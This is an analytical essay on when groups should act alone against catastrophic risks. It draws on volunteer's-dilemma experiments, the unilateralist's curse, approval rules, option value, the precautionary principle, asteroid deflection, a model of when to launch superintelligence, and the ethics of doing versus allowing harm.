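Psychologists studied a similar problem before economists did. After the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, newspapers claimed that almost 40 neighbours had watched and done nothing. Kopányi-Peuker (2018) notes in *Yes, I'll do it* that later research found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses. But the story prompted John Darley and Bibb Latané to stage emergencies, and they found that a person was less likely to report one when more bystanders seemed to be present. Because each group contained only one real participant and the rest were assistants, the experiment could show that individuals help less in larger groups, but not that victims are less likely to get help.

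In theory, individuals should volunteer less often in larger groups, and the share of rounds without any volunteer should rise from about 6% in pairs to 22% in groups of 12. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested this in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*. People played for money in groups of 2 to 12 for 20 rounds, and volunteering cost a quarter of what each player gained if anyone volunteered. Individuals did volunteer less in larger groups, but rounds without any volunteer became rarer as groups grew.

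The likely explanation is that people choose less precisely than the theory assumes. *Application* reanalyzes the same data and fits a model in which people usually pick the better option but sometimes pick the worse one. In that model, a person volunteers 67% of the time in a pair and 20% of the time in a group of 12, compared with 75% and 12% in the standard theory. The standard theory predicts that larger groups are more likely to end up with no volunteer, but the fitted rates imply the opposite, with nobody volunteering about 11% of the time in pairs and only 7% of the time in groups of 12. The standard prediction for large groups depends on almost everyone holding back, so it fails if even a few more people volunteer.

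Kopányi-Peuker tried much larger groups, in which each person decided only once. The benefit was 10 euros, and volunteering cost either 5 or 8. Every group of 15 or more had at least one volunteer. In the largest group with the high cost, the theoretical chance that nobody would volunteer was about 80%, yet 18% of its 92 members did. There was only one group of that size at each cost, so the group result is weak evidence, but the individual choices are more informative. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) summarizes the wider literature similarly, reporting that people are less willing to volunteer in larger groups, but that experiments typically don't find a lower chance of getting a volunteer.

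People can be just as willing to volunteer in a large group as in a small one. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people through an online labour market to rate forum comments for hate speech. They then offered every member of a team a bonus if at least one member rated another batch. Between 51% and 55% volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members, and about 93% could recall the team's size afterwards. When the researchers told another set of workers that the extra ratings had no purpose beyond the bonus, people in larger teams did volunteer less. Workers also volunteered more if they expected someone else to, whereas a purely self-interested person would volunteer less.

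These results make the simple worry that nobody will act when many could less convincing. If hundreds of laboratories could release a vaccine, it would be surprising if all of them waited for one another. People also seem more willing to volunteer when the purpose is obvious, as it is in preventing a catastrophe. *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma* (Guha, 2020) gives a theoretical reason to expect someone in a large group to act. If people dislike unknown odds, the chance that somebody acts may fall as a small group grows, but it reaches certainty in larger groups, because some members always volunteer.

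Small groups differ from large ones, and often only a few groups are able to reduce a catastrophic risk. In Kopányi-Peuker's groups of three, nobody volunteered in 33% of groups when volunteering cost 5 euros and in 59% when it cost 8. Volunteers in these experiments gave up only a few euros or some minutes of work, so the results are weak evidence of how people act when they risk their careers or their freedom.

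Even people who are willing to act may wait too long. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Linda Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes for one member to volunteer. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but in roughly two thirds of those cases nobody volunteered until the last moments. Waiting did no harm in the experiment because participants could see how much time was left, but in a pandemic nobody knows when it will be too late to act.

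The games also leave out the danger of too many volunteers. In the group of 92, about 17 people paid when one would have been enough, and the extra payments only wasted money. If 17 laboratories each released a vaccine, every release could add its own risk of backfiring. The willingness to volunteer that keeps large groups from failing in the volunteer's dilemma makes the unilateralist's curse worse.

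### When caution replaces judgement

Groups that know about the unilateralist's curse can overcorrect for it. In the mildest cases, a group raises its threshold for acting further than the number of other groups justifies. In the most extreme cases, it rejects an action because it is unilateral, without asking whether the action would do more good than harm.

The model that gave the thresholds also gives the size of this loss. The table shows the average gain per opportunity, assuming that opportunities to act arise repeatedly and that their true values and the errors each typically vary by 1 percentage point, as before.

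| Who can act, and how they decide | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One group, acting on any estimate above 0 | 0.28 |
| Four groups, each acting on any estimate above 0 | 0.23 |
| Four groups, each acting only on an estimate above 1 | 0.33 |
| Four groups that never act | 0 |

The curse somewhat reduces the four groups' average gain, and the right correction recovers more than that loss. But never acting is far worse than the curse, because the groups give up every good action to avoid the bad ones. A lone group that wrongly uses the threshold for four groups loses less, with its average gain falling from 0.28 to 0.22.

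These figures assume that good and bad opportunities are equally common. If the average opportunity has a value of −1, four groups that act on any estimate above zero lose about 0.18 percentage points per opportunity, and a complete ban would be better. This may be true of some technologies. Even then, a high enough threshold is better than a ban, because the groups would take only actions that are very likely to be good.

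Precautions that look reasonable when considered separately can also combine to block a needed action. Four laboratories might each adopt a threshold of 1 to cancel the unilateralist's curse, and then also agree that none of them will go ahead unless all four approve. An action worth +1 would happen about 94% of the time with the threshold alone, but about 6% of the time with both precautions.

Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that if a community is already biased against acting alone, their principle of conformity will make the bias worse. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War. Most people with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would be wrong, so a vote among them would have gone against it. Many now think Ellsberg was right. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable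 than unsuccessful ones, and that a vote including outsiders might have favored the leak. They also suspect that scientists today are less biased against independent action than scholars were before the Enlightenment, which would leave less over-caution for the principle to worsen.

In a 2022 essay, MacAskill thought that effective altruists already leaned toward too much caution. He had heard people cite unilateralism as an argument against competition between the movement's organizations, although a second charity working on the same problem doesn't necessarily endanger anyone. This is one insider's impression, and there is reason to be wary of it. The same essay praised Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and major donor, and concluded that the movement was managing the risk of doing harm fairly well. Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed six months later, and a jury later convicted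 him of fraud.

Another of MacAskill's observations fits that episode better. The harmful projects he had heard about mostly came from people who wanted power or didn't care what others thought, not from people who took the unilateralist's curse seriously and went ahead anyway. If so, warnings about unilateral action mainly restrain people who are already cautious and are less likely to start harmful projects.

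### Either may approve, or both must

Any rule for granting permission trades off two errors: blocking good actions and approving bad ones. In 1986 the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz compared organizations where any one of several people can accept a project with those where everyone must approve it. Suppose there are two judges, each of whom approves 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and their mistakes are independent. If either judge can accept a project, 96% of good projects and 51% of bad ones go ahead. If both must approve, those figures fall to 64% and 9%.

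| Rule | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| Either judge may approve | 96% | 51% |
| One judge decides alone | 80% | 30% |
| Both judges must approve | 64% | 9% |

If either judge may approve, a good project fails only when both reject it, which happens 4% of the time (20% × 20%). If both must approve, a bad project passes only when both mistakenly approve it, which happens 9% of the time (30% × 30%).

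Moving from the strict rule to the permissive one therefore saves 32 more of every 100 good projects and lets through 42 more of every 100 bad ones. If good and bad projects are equally common, the permissive rule is better only when missing a good project is more than 42/32, or about 1.3, times as bad as approving a bad one. If only a quarter of the projects are good, missing one has to be more than about 3.9 times as bad. If three quarters are good, the permissive rule is better even when missing a good project is only half as bad as approving a bad one.

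With more judges, the permissive rule, which requires only one approval, approves more projects, and the strict rule, which lets any judge block a project, approves fewer. With ten judges, the permissive rule approves 97% of bad projects and the strict rule approves only 11% of good ones. The difference between the rules is smaller if the judges rely on the same evidence, or if they become stricter under the permissive rule and more lenient under the strict one.

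For catastrophic risks, either acting or holding back can turn out to be the worse mistake. A release that backfires could cause a disaster, but withholding a good release could allow a pandemic it would have stopped. A group that wants the strict rule because "the stakes are high" also needs to show that acting would cause the larger loss.

### Signs of too much action and too little

Too much action is likely when many groups can act without permission and can't easily compare their estimates. It is even more likely when acting takes few resources or brings a private reward, as synthesizing horsepox might have for Tonix. If the action is irreversible, the risk also grows over time, because the groups must decide again every year not to act, and a release can happen if just one of them is too optimistic once.

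Too little action is likely when several parties each have a veto, or when a group treats every objection as a veto. It is also likely when only two or three groups can act and whichever one does will bear a heavy burden for everyone else's benefit. A community that punishes failed attempts and overlooks missed opportunities will tend to make both problems worse. Vetoes do the most damage when the danger is urgent, because otherwise a blocked proposal can be raised again later.

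Signs of too little action and signs of too much can appear together. A country may require a dozen signatures before anyone releases a virus, even though a single farmer with a blender can spread one, as in New Zealand. Careful groups then act too little and careless ones too much, and requiring another signature would slow down only the careful groups.

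## What doing nothing costs and when waiting pays

Collecting another signature takes time, and the expected harm from the delay depends on the background risk during that time. The pandemic example assumed this risk was 5%. Real groups have to estimate it, and a group that wants to act has a motive to overestimate it.

### The cost of inaction

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of inaction with the cost-benefit methods that American agencies use for road safety. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their risk estimates for the next hundred years come mostly from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10% for a disaster caused by artificial intelligence, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.90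 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then consider a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the decade's risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, about a twentieth of the total. In a population of 330 million, that would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Even if the government pays the full cost upfront and the benefit arrives only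 after ten years, discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is still worth $646 billion. Under the assumptions they consider more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The 0.1 points is the least supported figure, since Shulman and Thornley defend it as a low bar and don't derive it from evidence about each measure. More than half of the 17% comes from the AI estimate, which they call the most speculative of the three. Without it, the century's risk would be about 8%. But part of their case doesn't depend on forecasting unprecedented events. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Reducing their annual probability from 1% to 0.8% would be worth up to $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures in the package would cost.

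This is a strong argument against complacency but a much weaker one for acting alone, because governments can adopt these measures openly and the calculation leaves out the risk of backfire. On the most cautious figures, the package must lower the risk by about 0.062 percentage points to break even, so a 1 in 2,600 chance of causing an equally deadly catastrophe would wipe out the surplus. A laboratory that cites the high cost of inaction still has to show why its own release is a better response than lobbying for wastewater monitoring.

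### Dangers that remain

Removing one danger is worth less if another is likely to destroy whatever the group saves. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows this with a simple model. Suppose each century humanity survives has the same value, v, and every century carries the same total risk of extinction, T. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − T)/T. A risk of 20% per century makes the future worth four centuries, and a risk of 0.1% makes it worth almost a thousand.

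Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01v/T, where v is the value of a century and T is the total risk. This equals half a century's value if the total risk is 2%, but only a twentieth if it is 20%. In this model, a higher total risk weakens the case for reducing risk, because those who survive one danger soon meet another. People who warn that humanity faces very high risks usually think this strengthens the case.

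The effect on published estimates can be large. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad revisits a calculation by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological extinction by 1% of its current level. One of their models put the cost at between $0.125 and $5 per year of life saved, assuming humanity would otherwise last another million years. With a total extinction risk of 20% per century, the cost rises to between $50 and $200, and to between $250 and $1,000 if the spending lowers the risk only in the present century. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

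An important exception is that the total risk may be high now but fall permanently once humanity learns to manage its new technologies. If it stayed at 20% per century for two centuries and then fell to 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth would be worth about 16 centuries of human life, instead of a tenth of one. But if the dangerous period lasted twenty centuries, the same cut would be worth only about 0.4 centuries. Thorstad thinks the risk probably won't fall like this.

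Thorstad's argument hardly affects the cost-benefit case for the American package, which counts the lives of people alive today and looks only ten years ahead. It also doesn't change how r × e compares with b if the original danger and the backfire would both end the same future. Other dangers make that future less valuable, so they reduce the benefit of acting and the harm of a backfire in the same proportion. His argument is therefore a reason for donors to compare extinction prevention with malaria nets, but not for the laboratory to abstain.

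### Aversion to risk

A group might accept all the probabilities and still reject a gamble. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher choosing between a reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species and one where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected value, 50 species against 49, but it seems reasonable to prefer the first.

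A theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak allows this preference by giving more weight to worse outcomes. One version takes the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome and raises it to the power 1.5, so an even chance of seeing 100 species is worth about as much as seeing 35 for certain.

Pettigrew applies this rule to the future of humanity. He gives a billion years of happiness a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a billion years of misery a probability of 1 in 10 million, and he treats the misery as being as bad as the happiness is good. Under ordinary expected value, the happy future has 100 times the weight of the miserable one. With the power of 1.5, the happy future has about a fifth of the miserable one's weight. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so the rule ranks it below doing nothing and ranks hastening extinction highest of the three. Pettigrew expects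 many readers to take this as proof that one of the starting assumptions is wrong, but he does not take a side.

Risk aversion makes little difference to the laboratory's decision. If the only possible outcomes are catastrophe and no catastrophe, a 4% risk is better than a 5% risk however risk-averse the staff are. Risk aversion matters slightly if the backfire would be worse than the pandemic. In the running example, a backfire would have to be 2 times as bad as the pandemic to change the decision, and Pettigrew's version of Buchak's rule lowers that threshold to 1.98 times. The reversal Pettigrew describes depends on tiny chances of enormous gains and losses, so it should worry a group that hopes to secure an extremely good future at odds of 100,000 to 1 more than a group trying to stop an epidemic.

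A group that acts alone also has to decide whose attitude to risk counts. Pettigrew imagines eight roped hikers on a dangerous mountain, where five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks that a leader with no time to consult them should turn back, because people who choose for others should give extra weight to the cautious when serious harm is possible. He doesn't give the cautious a veto, since he thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable citizens find them too risky. The laboratory's position is harder than the leader's because it has no safe alternative, whereas she can lead everyone down safely.

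### Keeping the choice open

These calculations assume that the group must act now or never, but it can often wait. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why waiting can be valuable. Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. A developer who waits a year can still build, but nobody can restore the land after building. If better information is coming, building now also gives up the chance to use it. Henry showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often.

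Suppose releasing the vaccine would remove 2 percentage points of background risk, and its backfire risk is equally likely to be zero or 3%. The average backfire risk is 1.5%, so releasing now gains half a point on average. If a year of tests would reveal which figure is right, the laboratory could wait and release the vaccine only if the backfire risk was zero. It would then gain 2 points half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1 point. The extra half point is the option value of waiting. It comes entirely from the chance that the tests will change the decision, so waiting would gain nothing if the staff would release the vaccine whatever the tests showed.

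Arrow and Fisher's argument favours waiting because the land will still be there next year, but in a pandemic, waiting may mean losing the chance to act. If there is a 60% chance that the virus will reach almost everyone during the year of tests, the average gain from waiting falls from 1 point to 0.4, and the laboratory should release the vaccine now. When inaction is also irreversible, option value doesn't automatically favour waiting and can even favour acting early. For example, a city can reopen a live animal market a month after closing it, but it can't undo the spread of a virus from that market.

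Sometimes a small trial can provide the information without the full commitment, as when the Spanish team released vaccinated rabbits on a single island. But a small trial of a self-spreading vaccine might miss a rare mutation that appears only after the vaccine has passed through millions of people.

### How long to wait

Waiting can also make the action safer. Suppose the laboratory's vaccine has a 3% risk of backfiring. A year of study would reduce this to 1%, and a second year to 0.8%. Releasing the vaccine now would remove 2 of the 5 percentage points of background risk, but each year of delay would shrink that reduction by half a point.

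| When the laboratory releases | Background risk that remains | Backfire risk | Total, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| After one year | 3.5% | 1% | 4.5% |
| After two years | 4% | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Never | 5% | none | 5% |

The first year of study is worth the wait because it removes 2 points of backfire risk, while the delay loses half a point. A second year would remove only 0.2 points and lose another half point, so it isn't worth waiting for. Releasing the vaccine after one or two years is still better than never releasing it, so critics who rightly show that a release today would be too dangerous haven't shown that the laboratory should abandon it.

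How long a group should wait depends on how quickly the danger does its damage. Waiting a second year would be worthwhile if each year of delay added less than 0.2 points of risk. Many catastrophic risks are that slow. On the more generous estimate, the American package would remove half a point of risk over a decade, or about 0.05 points a year. A group facing such a danger can spend a good deal of time studying it, while a laboratory in the first weeks of a pandemic may have to decide within days.

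Groups rarely know how much a year of study will achieve. They can guard against endless postponement by writing down beforehand which results would lead them to act and which would lead them to stop. Otherwise, a group can always ask for one more year if it is nervous or call the existing evidence sufficient if it is eager.

### Precaution against both dangers

Many people would call waiting the precautionary choice. The precautionary principle has weak and strong forms. Under the weak form in the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures when serious or irreversible damage threatens. Strong forms forbid an action that might cause serious harm until its supporters show that it is safe.

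The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids everything. Releasing the vaccine might cause a catastrophe, and withholding it or spending a year on tests might allow one, so the principle forbids all three. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. For example, they vividly imagine harm from a new vaccine but more easily accept deaths from a natural disease.

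Defenders of the principle could reply that it applies only to actions, not omissions. That would settle the laboratory's question, but it assumes that causing harm is worse than allowing it, which they would have to argue for separately.

The philosopher Daniel Steel gave a better reply in 2014. He argues that a precaution should be proportional to the danger. It must be consistent, meaning the standard that justifies it must not also forbid it. It should also be efficient, so a group with several consistent precautions should choose one with lower costs.

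Suppose the laboratory decides that any scientifically plausible route to catastrophe calls for a precaution. The pandemic meets this standard, but so does releasing the vaccine, which could plausibly mutate into something harmful. The standard therefore rules out the release. It allows surveillance and faster production of ordinary vaccines, which have no comparable route to catastrophe. Steel's version therefore does give advice, and the advice is good when a group has been treating its own plan and inaction as the only options.

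It helps less when every option could plausibly end in catastrophe. The laboratory could then adopt a stricter standard, such as counting only risks of 2% or more, which would allow a vaccine with a 1% risk of backfiring but not one with a 3% risk. But a group that wants to act could choose a standard that its own plan happens to meet, so it is more honest to compare the two risks directly.

### The deflection dilemma

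Asteroids are a hard case because the natural danger is small and fairly well understood, while the danger from the technology for deflecting them depends on human behaviour. The astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) write in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions* that an asteroid about 1.5 km across would strike with the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people. They put the chance of discovering one on a collision course during the twenty-first century at about 1 in 5,000. Some weapons scientists wanted to prepare by developing nuclear explosives that could push an asteroid off course.

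Sagan and Ostro replied that the same technology could push a harmless asteroid into the Earth. This would be harder than deflecting one, but not many times harder. They calculated that explosions in 2070 totalling about 60 megatons could put the asteroid 1991 OA on a collision course. Among the hundred or so large asteroids then known, a suitable one would come along about once a century. But a full survey would find around 2,000, and an attacker might then have to wait only a few years. They did not trust deterrence to prevent this, because in 1945 Hitler had ordered the destruction of what his own people needed to survive.

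Sagan also liked to tell the story of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily that drained a marsh to improve public health. According to Skeptic magazine, the marsh had kept out the city's enemies, who wiped out the inhabitants once it was drained.

At odds of 5,000 to 1 against a natural impact, even a perfect defence could reduce risk by only 0.02 percentage points per century (r × e). It would do more harm than good if the chance of an equally deadly misuse (b) were above 1 in 5,000. Sagan and Ostro thought the chance of misuse was unknown but probably much higher than the chance of a natural impact.

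They did support a $300 million survey by six telescopes, which would find more than 95% of the asteroids at least 1 km across within 30 years. They argued that humanity would lose "almost nothing" by waiting to build a defence until it found a threat, because the survey would probably give decades of warning. This is close to Arrow and Fisher's case, since humanity can still build the defence later, but a technology that has spread is hard to take back.

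Comets weaken this argument because those from the outer solar system may give only a few months' warning, and comets could account for up to a quarter of the serious danger. Waiting might therefore leave a risk of about 1 in 20,000 per century that a defence already in place could in principle have removed. Sagan and Ostro accepted that risk because they thought a defence against such comets was unaffordable and would bring even worse dangers.

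The main reply is that asteroids make terrible weapons. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, an analysis for philanthropists, points out that an attacker would have to wait for a suitable asteroid, could use it only once and would probably harm its own side. Other countries would see the asteroid coming for months or years and could push it away again. Defending would also be easier than attacking, because a defender only has to make the asteroid miss the Earth. Engineered diseases would be a much cheaper way to kill most of humanity.

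These points make a deliberate attack by a rational government very unlikely. They are less reassuring about the irrational leader whom Sagan and Ostro feared. Founders Pledge also concedes that armed forces sometimes pursue weapons of doubtful military use, as the Soviet Union did with biological ones. The reply that an asteroid could be pushed away again assumes that several countries would have the technology and be watching. Sagan and Ostro considered it "wildly unrealistic" to rely on countries to check one another in this way. To justify a standing nuclear defence, the probability of misuse would have to be below about 1 in 5,000 per century, and Founders Pledge gives no figure that would settle whether it is.

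In practice, detection has come first. Astronomers have tracked the great majority of large asteroids, and each one found to be harmless lowers the background risk. In 2022 NASA tested deflection by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid, without a nuclear explosive. That kind of test leaves the nuclear option for later, when a real threat may justify it.

### The price of delaying superintelligence

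Delay does almost no harm with asteroids, but it could do great harm if the technology would save many lives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers when to launch an AI that far exceeds human abilities. He compares the decision to a heart patient's choice of whether and when to have a risky operation, rather than to Russian roulette, because refusing the operation is dangerous too.

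The simplest version of his model counts only the life expectancy of people alive today. They have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they would have about 1,400. A launch with a chance x of killing everyone therefore raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true when x is below 97%. This threshold depends heavily on how many years a successful launch would add. If it added only 20, the threshold would fall to 33%.

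Bostrom then adds the option of delaying the launch. Each year of waiting gives safety researchers time to lower the launch risk, but about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit. The table shows the best delays from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for two starting risks. The rates of progress are relative, so a 10% improvement lowers a 20% risk to 18%.

| Yearly improvement in safety | Best delay if the risk starts at 20% | Best delay if the risk starts at 80% |
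|---|---|---|
| None | none | none |
| 1% | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.9 years |
| 99% | 9.5 months | 1.1 years |

The laboratory faces the same problem when it decides how long to delay a launch. Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and research cuts it by 10% a year. The first year of research lowers the risk by 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and 80% of them would have benefited from an immediate launch, so about 2% of people lose that benefit. Waiting is therefore barely worthwhile. If research cuts the risk by 50% a year, the first year lowers it by 10 points, and waiting remains worthwhile until the risk has fallen to about 3.4%. Very fast progress shortens the best delay because the risk soon becomes low. Very slow progress can also shorten it, because waiting reduces the risk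 so little.

The best delay also depends on values. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best choice in the basic model is to launch immediately. If each future year of life counts for 3% less than the year before, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, the best delay returns to zero. Because the results are so sensitive to these assumptions, the model is useful for identifying which assumptions matter but can't be used to set a launch date.

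In a later version of the model, decision-makers don't know the launch risk and learn about it from repeated tests. They do best by launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing. The tests have option value for the same reason as the laboratory's, and Bostrom stresses that this value depends on whether decision-makers would hold off after a failed test.

The most serious objection, which Haggstrom raises in *Full speed ahead!*, is that Bostrom's model ignores future generations. Haggstrom also doubts that most people alive today would accept even a 1% chance of extinction in return for living to 1,000. He notes that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, and thinks nobody should take such a risk without the support of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom acknowledges that he counts only existing people and says that his analysis does not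 by itself imply any particular policy. He also cites his 2003 work, which found that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay makes extinction less likely.

An earlier analysis, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that humanity might rationally accept a launch risk of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more. Concern for future generations lowers the acceptable risk, but how far depends partly on how long humanity would otherwise survive, so Thorstad's question about the remaining dangers matters here too.

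An attempt to delay can fail even when a delay would be worthwhile in theory. Bostrom warns that pausing too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help. Developers may carry on in secret, or computer hardware may keep improving during the pause, so that progress is dangerously abrupt when it ends. A short moratorium may also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

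## Whether allowing a catastrophe is as bad as causing one

Every calculation so far has counted a death the group causes the same as a death it fails to prevent. Many people think this is a mistake, because harming someone takes a much stronger justification than failing to help them, even if the loss is the same. If they are right, the laboratory might be wrong to release its vaccine even though doing so would lower the total risk from 5% to about 4%.

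### Doing harm and allowing it

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes two cases that the philosopher Philippa Foot used to illustrate the distinction. In one, a judge can stop a riot that would kill five people only by framing and killing an innocent man. In the other, the driver of a trolley can avoid five people on the track only by turning onto a line where he will kill one. Foot thought the driver may turn but the judge may not frame and kill the man. The driver will kill someone whatever he does, so he should kill as few people as possible, whereas the judge is choosing between killing one person and letting five die.

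Judith Jarvis Thomson complicated this by giving the choice to a bystander. Unlike the driver, a bystander who did nothing would only be letting the five die, yet turning the trolley still seems permissible to many people, though Thomson later decided it was wrong. But the bystander redirects an existing danger, while a vaccine that mutated would be a new danger. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, discuss another of Foot's cases that is closer to the laboratory's situation. Someone is driving to rescue five people from the tide and can reach them in time only by running over a person on a narrow path. Most people think the rescuer must stop.

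Warren Quinn used two cases to isolate the difference between causing a death and allowing one. In both, Henry is in a room with a device that can set off an explosion and kill Bill. In the first case, the explosion happens unless Henry moves, and he can save five other people by staying still. In the second, it happens if Henry moves, and he can save the five only by moving. Quinn thought Henry may stay still in the first case but may not move in the second, although Bill dies and the five live in both.

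Quinn thought that people can sometimes be guilty even when they stay still. If a passenger could stop a train before it hits someone on the track, but lets it run because he wants to reach his destination, Quinn would say that he kills that person. By the same reasoning, if the vaccine escaped by accident and the staff chose not to contain it because they wanted it to spread, they would be about as responsible as if they had released it.

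Quinn defended the distinction between causing harm and allowing it by appealing to people's authority over their own bodies. He argued that if others may injure a man whenever they would gain more than he would lose, his body belongs to the community rather than to him, and the community can use it for whatever does the most good.

Shelly Kagan argued that it is very hard to say what the distinction between causing and allowing harm consists of. By one natural test, a person merely allows a harm if it would have happened even had that person never existed. Kagan imagines a king who refuses to feed his younger brother, who then starves. Without the king, the brother would have inherited the throne and lived, so by this test the king killed him, although the king clearly only let him die. Another test is whether the harm would still have happened if the person had acted differently, but this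 makes every failure to rescue a killing.

Kagan also argues that the distinction doesn't explain why the driver on the narrow path must stop. Driving on would kill one person and save five, and the driver would be doing both. To forbid it, one must also claim that reasons against harming people are stronger than reasons for benefiting them. Anyone who objects to the vaccine release on these grounds needs both the distinction and this further claim, because the release could prevent a catastrophe as well as cause one.

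In 2015 Fiona Woollard built on Foot and Quinn to defend the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Frances Howard-Snyder had objected that Quinn's argument would work as well for any arbitrary set of rights, such as rights over only the upper half of the body. Woollard replies that a body belongs to someone only if other people may not intrude on it by causing harm or demand its use whenever they need help. A rule against causing harm protects against intrusion, and permission to allow harm protects against such demands. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a review of her book, argues that her account of the distinction misses some clear cases of doing harm. This is a problem for the details of her account, but it leaves her explanation of why the distinction matters largely intact.

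A live virus that enters people's bodies without their consent is a very clear case of intrusion, so if Woollard's defence applies to anyone, it applies to the laboratory. But it does not show how much stronger the case for acting has to be.

### A weight on caused harm

One way to make the disagreement precise is to put a weight, k, on the harm that the group would cause. The group should then act only if

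r × e > k × b.

If causing a catastrophe is as bad as allowing one, k is 1 and the original rule applies. If k is 3, a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe counts as much as a 3% chance of allowing one. The release would remove 2 percentage points of risk and add 1, so it breaks even when k is 2. Two people who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about the release, since someone with a k of 1.5 would support it and someone with a k of 3 would oppose it.

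The table gives the break-even weight for each of the three vaccines in the running example.

| Who releases the vaccine | Risk removed (points) | Risk added (points) | Break-even weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| An unprepared actor | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| A legitimate institution, later | 2.4 | 0.5 | 4.8 |

Someone with a k of 3 would oppose the group's release but support the institution's. A high weight is therefore a reason to make the vaccine safer before anyone uses it, but not always a reason to abandon it.

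Ordinary moral judgements suggest a weight k well above 2. If it is wrong to run over one person to save five, k must be at least 5, and releasing the vaccine would be justified only if its backfire risk were below 0.4%. The weight also multiplies any difference in severity. If a backfire would be 1.5 times as bad as the pandemic, the break-even weight falls from 2 to about 1.3.

The weight may be lower for a group that created the danger. Suppose someone put poison in a teapot this morning and can now either warn the person who is about to drink from it or save five strangers from drowning. Hanna thinks the poisoner should give the warning, which suggests that letting one's own past action kill somebody is worse than ordinarily letting someone die. Similarly, if the pandemic had escaped from the laboratory itself, the staff could not treat its victims as people they had merely failed to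 help.

### When enough is at stake

Deontologists, who think some actions are wrong even when they lead to the best outcome, rarely want k to be infinite. An infinite weight would rule out an ordinary vaccine that killed one person in a hundred million. Many of them accept threshold deontology, the view that the constraint against causing harm no longer applies when enough is at stake. The legal defence of necessity reflects a similar idea.

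The threshold can be a ratio of benefit to harm. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* explains that on such a view, killing one person to save three is wrong because the benefit is too small relative to the harm, but killing one to save billions is permissible. The threshold can also be a net total, so that the constraint gives way once an action would save, for example, a million more people than it kills.

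These two versions can give opposite answers about catastrophic risks. Suppose the pandemic and a backfire would each kill a billion people. The release would then prevent 20 million deaths on average and cause 10 million. If the threshold is a total of a million lives, the net gain of 10 million exceeds it. If the threshold is a ratio, the laboratory would save only two people for each one it killed, which is worse than killing one to save three. A deadlier catastrophe wouldn't change the ratio, because both numbers would increase in the same proportion. A group that says the stakes are too high for ordinary morality is assuming that the threshold is a total, and it should explain why.

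Counting a 2% chance of saving a billion people as saving 20 million needs an explanation. Most of the time the pandemic would not have become a catastrophe anyway, and the group would have exposed the world to a new danger for nothing.

Critics, including the legal philosopher Larry Alexander, object that any threshold is arbitrary. If the threshold is a million lives, a release that would save 999,999 more people than it killed is wrong, but becomes right if it would save one more. Yet nobody thinks that saving one life would by itself justify causing so many deaths. Making k fall gradually as the stakes rise would avoid the sudden jump, but someone would still have to choose how quickly it falls.

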